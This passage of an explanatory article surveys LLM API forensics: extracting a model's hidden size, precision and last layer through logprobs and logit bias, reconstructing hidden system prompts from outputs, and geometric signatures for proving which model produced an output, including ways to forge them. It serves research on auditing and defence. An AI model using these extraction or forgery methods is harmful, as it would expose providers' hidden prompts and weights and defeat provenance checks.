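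OpenAI found a less disruptive fix, though Finlayson and colleagues had seen no obvious one that would preserve both the model's architecture and the API's usefulness. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs but stopped the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March, two weeks after Finlayson's team had finished collecting data. The developer had been using the bias to see the probabilities of particular tokens and asked for a workaround, so the fix did make the API less useful to at least one person. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the API now returned 20 logprobs instead of five. Carlini and colleagues say Google changed its API too, but they don't give details.

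*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how 20 logprobs can reveal the numerical format in which a model computes its logits. The softmax shifts all the logits by one shared constant, so they search for the shift that turns the logprobs back into numbers a given format can store. From a single API call, they found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed their logits in a 32-bit format, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in a 16-bit one.

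### Access in late 2026

Both companies have since withdrawn logprobs from many of their newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for logprobs unless they turn the model's reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two offer no logprobs. OpenAI still offers logit bias, but only on some models in its Chat Completions API.

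Google once promoted logprobs in a step-by-step guide, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Later, developers in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that requests that had worked the day before were failing. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. The reply on Google's forum was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended.

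It is uncertain why companies restricted their APIs. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests they did so "perhaps in response" to the two teams' results. This explanation fits OpenAI's change in March 2024, but it is a guess for the newer restrictions. An error message that users quote in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* states only that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

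If an API returns one logprob for each token it generates, a rough measurement is still possible without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues use odd strings of characters as prompts, which make the model spread its probability over many tokens. They sample each prompt repeatedly, keep the tokens that appear under every prompt, and look for the drop in the smaller table of their logprobs. On 32 open models, the average error was 23%, and four results were exact. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, compared with the $200 that Carlini and colleagues paid for an exact answer. The method also works best at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random, but OpenAI's guide also rules out that setting when reasoning is on.

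A model's text output alone reveals some information about its total size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives conservative lower bounds on the number of parameters from how a model continues famous texts, such as classical literature and religious works. The method needs no logprobs, so a provider cannot keep a model's size entirely secret by withdrawing them.

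### Recovering hidden prompts

Finlayson's later work with Nazir and colleagues weakens his earlier argument that cheaper outputs do little harm. They used the low dimension of the outputs to reconstruct prompts that a user cannot see. With Meta's Llama 2 Chat as the target, they recovered 60% of a set of coding prompts word for word, compared with 17% for the best previous method. Without extra training, their method did much worse on system messages, the standing instructions that companies most want to hide. It scored 34 and 38 on two sets of these, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts, where 100 is a perfect match of tokens. It also transferred poorly to other models. After training on Llama 2, it scored 38 on ordinary prompts given to Mistral 7B, while a rival method that uses only text scored 61. The team warns companies not to rely on cost to protect sensitive prompts, and notes that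 removing logit bias would block this particular attack.

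## Can an output prove which model produced it?

The model image, whose dimension reveals a model's hidden size, also identifies the model. Finlayson and his co-authors have built three tests on this kind of geometry. The tests check whether an output lies in a model's image, whether it lies on an ellipse within that image, and whether the model could have ranked the tokens in the order observed. The researchers call each property a signature. Each signature is harder to fake than the one published before it, but all three tests need more data than most companies' APIs now return.

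### The image

To test an output against a model, an auditor collects enough of the model's outputs to build its image, then tries to write the new output as a weighted sum of those outputs. If the sum matches the new output almost exactly, the new output lies in the image. In the toy model, the logprob gap between B and A is always 8/13 of the gap between A and C. In a rival model with W = (0.60, 0.70, 0.30), the ratio is always 1/3, so a single output is enough to tell the two models apart.

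In the 2024 API paper, Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70m, whose developers published many checkpoints, or snapshots saved during training. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fit that checkpoint's image, but not the images of the checkpoints just before and after it or of any similar model. This is because two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 50,304-dimensional space normally share only the origin. The auditor can run this test without knowing the prompt.

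Because the image is so sensitive, it could also show what kind of update a company has made:

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither logits nor image | No update |
| Logits but not image | New hidden prompt, or finetuning of only part of the model |
| Image, by a low-rank amount | LoRA update |
| Image | Full finetuning |

Finetuning is further training of a finished model. LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains fewer parameters by adding a correction AB to a weight matrix, where A has only a few columns and B only a few rows. Finlayson and colleagues proposed looking for such a correction to W by comparing outputs from before and after an update, but they left the algorithm to future work. In *Origin Tracer*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) detected LoRA finetuning in tests on 31 open models, but their method needs the inputs and outputs of each layer, which no ordinary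 API provides. They also looked for LoRA in the attention layers. An update confined to those layers leaves W and the image unchanged, so it would fall under a new prompt or a partial finetune in the table.

The same sensitivity makes the signature easy to remove. If a company sold access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, a matching image would reveal the violation even if a hidden prompt disguised the model's identity. But Finlayson and colleagues concede that the company could avoid a match by finetuning the model slightly, so a mismatch does not rule out a violation.

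Someone who has extracted an expensive model's image can also pass off a cheap model as the expensive one by adjusting the cheap model's outputs to lie in that image. In the toy model, this only means choosing logprobs with the ratio 8/13.

### The ellipse

Nearly every current model normalises its hidden vector just before the last layer. The common RMS norm divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, so the result always has length √d and lies on a sphere. The model then scales each entry by a learned factor, sometimes adds a learned shift, and multiplies by W. These steps stretch and rotate the sphere into an ellipse. With a hidden size of 1, as in the toy model, normalisation would leave only h = 1 and h = −1, so the "ellipse" would be two points on the line that forms the image.

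Carlini and colleagues had already described this constraint, and a way to recover the ellipse, in an appendix to their 2024 paper. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson and colleagues used it to test which model produced an output. Someone who knows the last layer can reverse its steps and check whether the resulting vector has the right length. They tried this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' images, which forged the older signature, so only the ellipse could distinguish the models. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint.

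To forge the signature by the obvious route, an attacker would have to reconstruct the ellipse from outputs. Its equation has d(d+3)/2 unknown coefficients, so the attacker needs about that many outputs, and each one takes more queries as d grows. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
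| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| 70B-scale model at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

A rival company could afford $150,000, so the cost of queries alone is weak protection. The computation is a bigger obstacle, because fitting the ellipse for a model with hidden size d means solving about d²/2 equations with as many unknowns. At a hidden size of 4,096, the table of coefficients would have about 70 trillion entries. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, and therefore to d⁶. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the last layer of a tiny model with a hidden size of 64 quite accurately. They then timed the fitting for ellipses of 8 to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model,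 though they warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide.

Faster matrix multiplication would speed up the general method. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and in 2025 nobody knew whether the exponent ω could be as low as 2, so the paper gave d⁴ as the lowest conceivable running time. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With that exponent, the method's running time scales as d^4.5, which at a hidden size of 8,192 is about 90 times the earlier minimum. This matters little in practice, because the algorithms people can actually use have exponents much closer to 3. The proof also doesn't exclude a shortcut that avoids these equations. Finlayson and colleagues know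 of none but cannot rule one out, so they call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

### Settling a dispute over an output

Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires each provider to share its ellipse with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the provider denies having generated it, the third party checks whether the output's logprobs lie on the provider's ellipse. The third party needs neither the prompt nor the rest of the model.

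The scheme resembles a message authentication code, where the sender and receiver share a secret key and the sender uses it to attach a tag to each message. Here the ellipse is the key, and the position of the logprobs is the tag. A match shows only that the output came from someone who holds the key. The third party holds it too, so a provider could still claim that the ellipse had leaked.

A dishonest user could also collect genuine outputs and splice them together so that their top tokens spell out whatever text the user wants. Each output would pass the test. The paper suggests two defences. The provider could keep a database of everything its model has produced, but this might be too expensive. Or the verifier could reconstruct the preceding text from the logprobs, as Nazir and colleagues did with hidden prompts, and check the sequence is consistent. The second defence is more practical,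 but it relies on a judgement about likelihood instead of an exact geometric test.

The larger difficulty is that the user needs the logprobs, and chatbot users normally see only text. A screenshot of a harmful conversation, for example, has no logprobs to check. A top-k list with fewer than d tokens can rule a model out but can't confirm one.

Other methods avoid some of these problems but have drawbacks. Watermarks leave a statistical pattern in the text itself, but the provider has to add them, and detecting them takes many tokens. A system called zkLLM offers a much stronger guarantee, because it can prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an output. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that each proof takes several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model.

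### Token rankings

In his April 2026 lecture, Finlayson listed an unforgeable signature as an open problem. Two months later, Finlayson, Andreas Grivas of the University of Edinburgh, Ren and Swayamdipta proposed one in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. This signature uses only the order of the tokens from most to least likely, not their probabilities.

The toy model can produce only two of the six possible rankings of its three tokens: B, A, C when h is positive and C, A, B when h is negative. A random matrix with seven rows and three columns allows 352 of 5,040 rankings, or 7%. The share shrinks extremely fast as models grow. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden size of 400 can produce about 10^2,609 of roughly 10^130,271 rankings. A full ranking from one model is therefore almost certainly impossible for any other model to produce.

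Finlayson and colleagues tested 100 token rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M. For each ranking, they used a linear program to search for a hidden vector that would put the tokens in that order. They then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. After that step, the model could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings.

To forge this signature, an attacker would have to build a matrix that can produce the same rankings, and the paper proves that this is hard. The proof uses the case d = 2, where each token's row of W is a point on a plane and the hidden vector is a direction. The ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns through half a circle, neighbouring points swap places one pair at a time until the order is fully reversed. Some sequences of swaps follow these rules but can't be produced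 by any arrangement of points, and the smallest example has five points. Mathematicians had already shown that deciding whether a suitable arrangement exists is complete for a class of problems called ∃ℝ. Any fast method for building W from rankings could be used to answer that question, so building W is at least as hard. Problems that are hard for ∃ℝ are also NP-hard, so a fast method for one of them would also solve many problems that have no known fast method.

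The NP-hardness result covers only the worst case. It doesn't show that the matrices of trained language models are hard to rebuild, and many NP-hard problems are manageable on typical examples. The practical evidence is one small experiment. Finlayson and colleagues generated rankings from a random 128-by-64 matrix and used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to fit another matrix to them. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, and with more than 50 the fitting generally failed. Each successful fit failed on all 2,000 new rankings from the original matrix. A determined attacker would also try methods other than gradient descent.

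The word "unforgeable" in the title refers only to forging the matrix, whereas the ellipse paper had defined forgery as producing a single false output that passes the test. Finlayson and colleagues say that this easier task remains an open question for both signatures. A trivial forgery is possible because if h gives a certain ranking, −h gives its reverse, so anyone can reverse a genuine full ranking to get a new one that passes. Flipping the sign of every centred logprob likewise produces an output that passes the ellipse test for a model that adds no shift. These forgeries put the least likely token first, so they would convince nobody. The hardness proof doesn't establish whether someone could forge a plausible output, which is what matters for a court.

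### Signing without leaking the last layer

Full rankings also reveal roughly what W looks like. Tokens whose rows in W point in similar directions tend to rise and fall in the rankings together. With enough rankings, an attacker can measure these correlations and approximate the model's image, and the singular values again drop after index d. Companies that hide probabilities but reveal full rankings therefore still expose information about the model, although the approximation is far too rough to forge the signature.

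A shorter list can prevent the leak and keep the signature. For Pythia 70M, Finlayson and colleagues put the useful range at roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens. At 370, half of the 100 test rankings were impossible for a sister model trained on similar data. Below about 16,000, the matrix an attacker could reconstruct resembled the real one less than the sister model's matrix did. As a cautious choice, the team suggests a list length of d, which reveals the hidden size but protects the weights. Closely related models need longer lists to tell them apart. It took 2,481 tokens to separate one ranking of the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its instruction-tuned version.

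Current APIs fall far short of this. The endpoints (individual models offered by particular providers) that Chauvin and colleagues found to return logprobs gave 5 to 20 per token. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing logit bias with a forbidden-token list. A drawback of such a list is that a user could get a longer ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again, though this takes one call per token.

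The paper gives the example of someone who claims to have leaked the weights of a private model. A few rankings from the company's API would test the claim. If the leaked W can't produce those rankings, the files don't match the model now behind the API. If it can, the leaker almost certainly has the real W. The paper concludes that the leaker must have the true model weights, but the test covers only the last layer, so the rest of the files could still be fake.

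### Monitoring without a signature

That limit also matters to ordinary customers. Providers can save money by quantising a model, or storing its weights at lower precision, but this can make the model worse. The ellipse paper notes that quantisation should not affect the signature, because providers generally leave the last layer alone. A customer who checked only the ellipse would therefore miss this kind of downgrade, which many worry about.

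Statistical monitoring can catch changes anywhere in the model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the prompt "x", request one token with its top logprobs, and compare the average logprobs over time. Averaging smooths out the small differences between responses to identical requests. On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of finetuning, though LoRA updates were hard to detect with every method they tried. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, while collecting a model's image costs hundreds of dollars.

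They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers, replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Nobody confirmed the changes, so some may be false alarms. The test also can't show what changed. It would make sense to run the test continuously and use something like Finlayson's table of updates when it detects a possible change.

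Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned logprobs, so the same group, joined by two new co-authors, developed a test that needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. When sampling randomness is set to its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can alter which of the two it outputs. They ran the method on 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods. To show why such tests matter, they cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

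Detecting a change is easier than showing that a provider is cheating, because honest providers run the same model with different settings and hidden prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider is secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, and counts those that are still unusually improbable. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, a test of 200 requests, costing under $0.16, detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method can't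 check closed models such as Claude or GPT.

For most customers, these tests are more useful than signatures today because they work with the data that APIs return. Signatures are better for the rarer question of whose model produced a particular output, which a statistical difference could not settle.

### Reflection 70B and the case for forensics

Finlayson opened his April lecture with the case of Reflection 70B, which the company HyperWrite promoted in September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. Three days after the announcement, a Twitter user alleged that its API was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and filtering the word "claude" out of the answers. Liang and colleagues report that the model's downloadable weights came from Llama 3, although the company had said Llama 3.1.

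An image or ellipse check could have tested the allegation about the API, but only with full outputs from both Reflection and Claude. A year later, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs. A company that secretly resells another company's model also has good reason to return only text. The suspicion about Reflection came from odd behaviour in its text.

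In the lecture, Finlayson listed broader questions that motivate forensics: whether a model trained on *New York Times* articles or someone's medical records, whether a company may distil another's model (train its own on the other's outputs), and who is accountable when an output causes harm. Signatures help mainly with the last question. They reveal nothing about training data, and distillation produces a new model with its own signature. Finlayson also said that finetuning can erase a signature while preserving a model's abilities, and that two models can behave alike without either being a copy.

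In the second half, the students acted as a legislature drafting a law on AI transparency, divided into groups such as AI companies, researchers and authors. Finlayson's slides offered ten suggestions to start the debate but don't indicate which he supports. One would require APIs to return token probabilities, which would restore the data that the image and ellipse tests need. Another would place weights with a neutral third party, who could then check outputs against the ellipse. A third would require a public hash, a short code calculated from the weights, for every deployed version. A hash identifies the weights a company has registered, but it doesn't show that the company's API is running them. A signature could provide some of that evidence by tying the API's outputs to the registered last layer.
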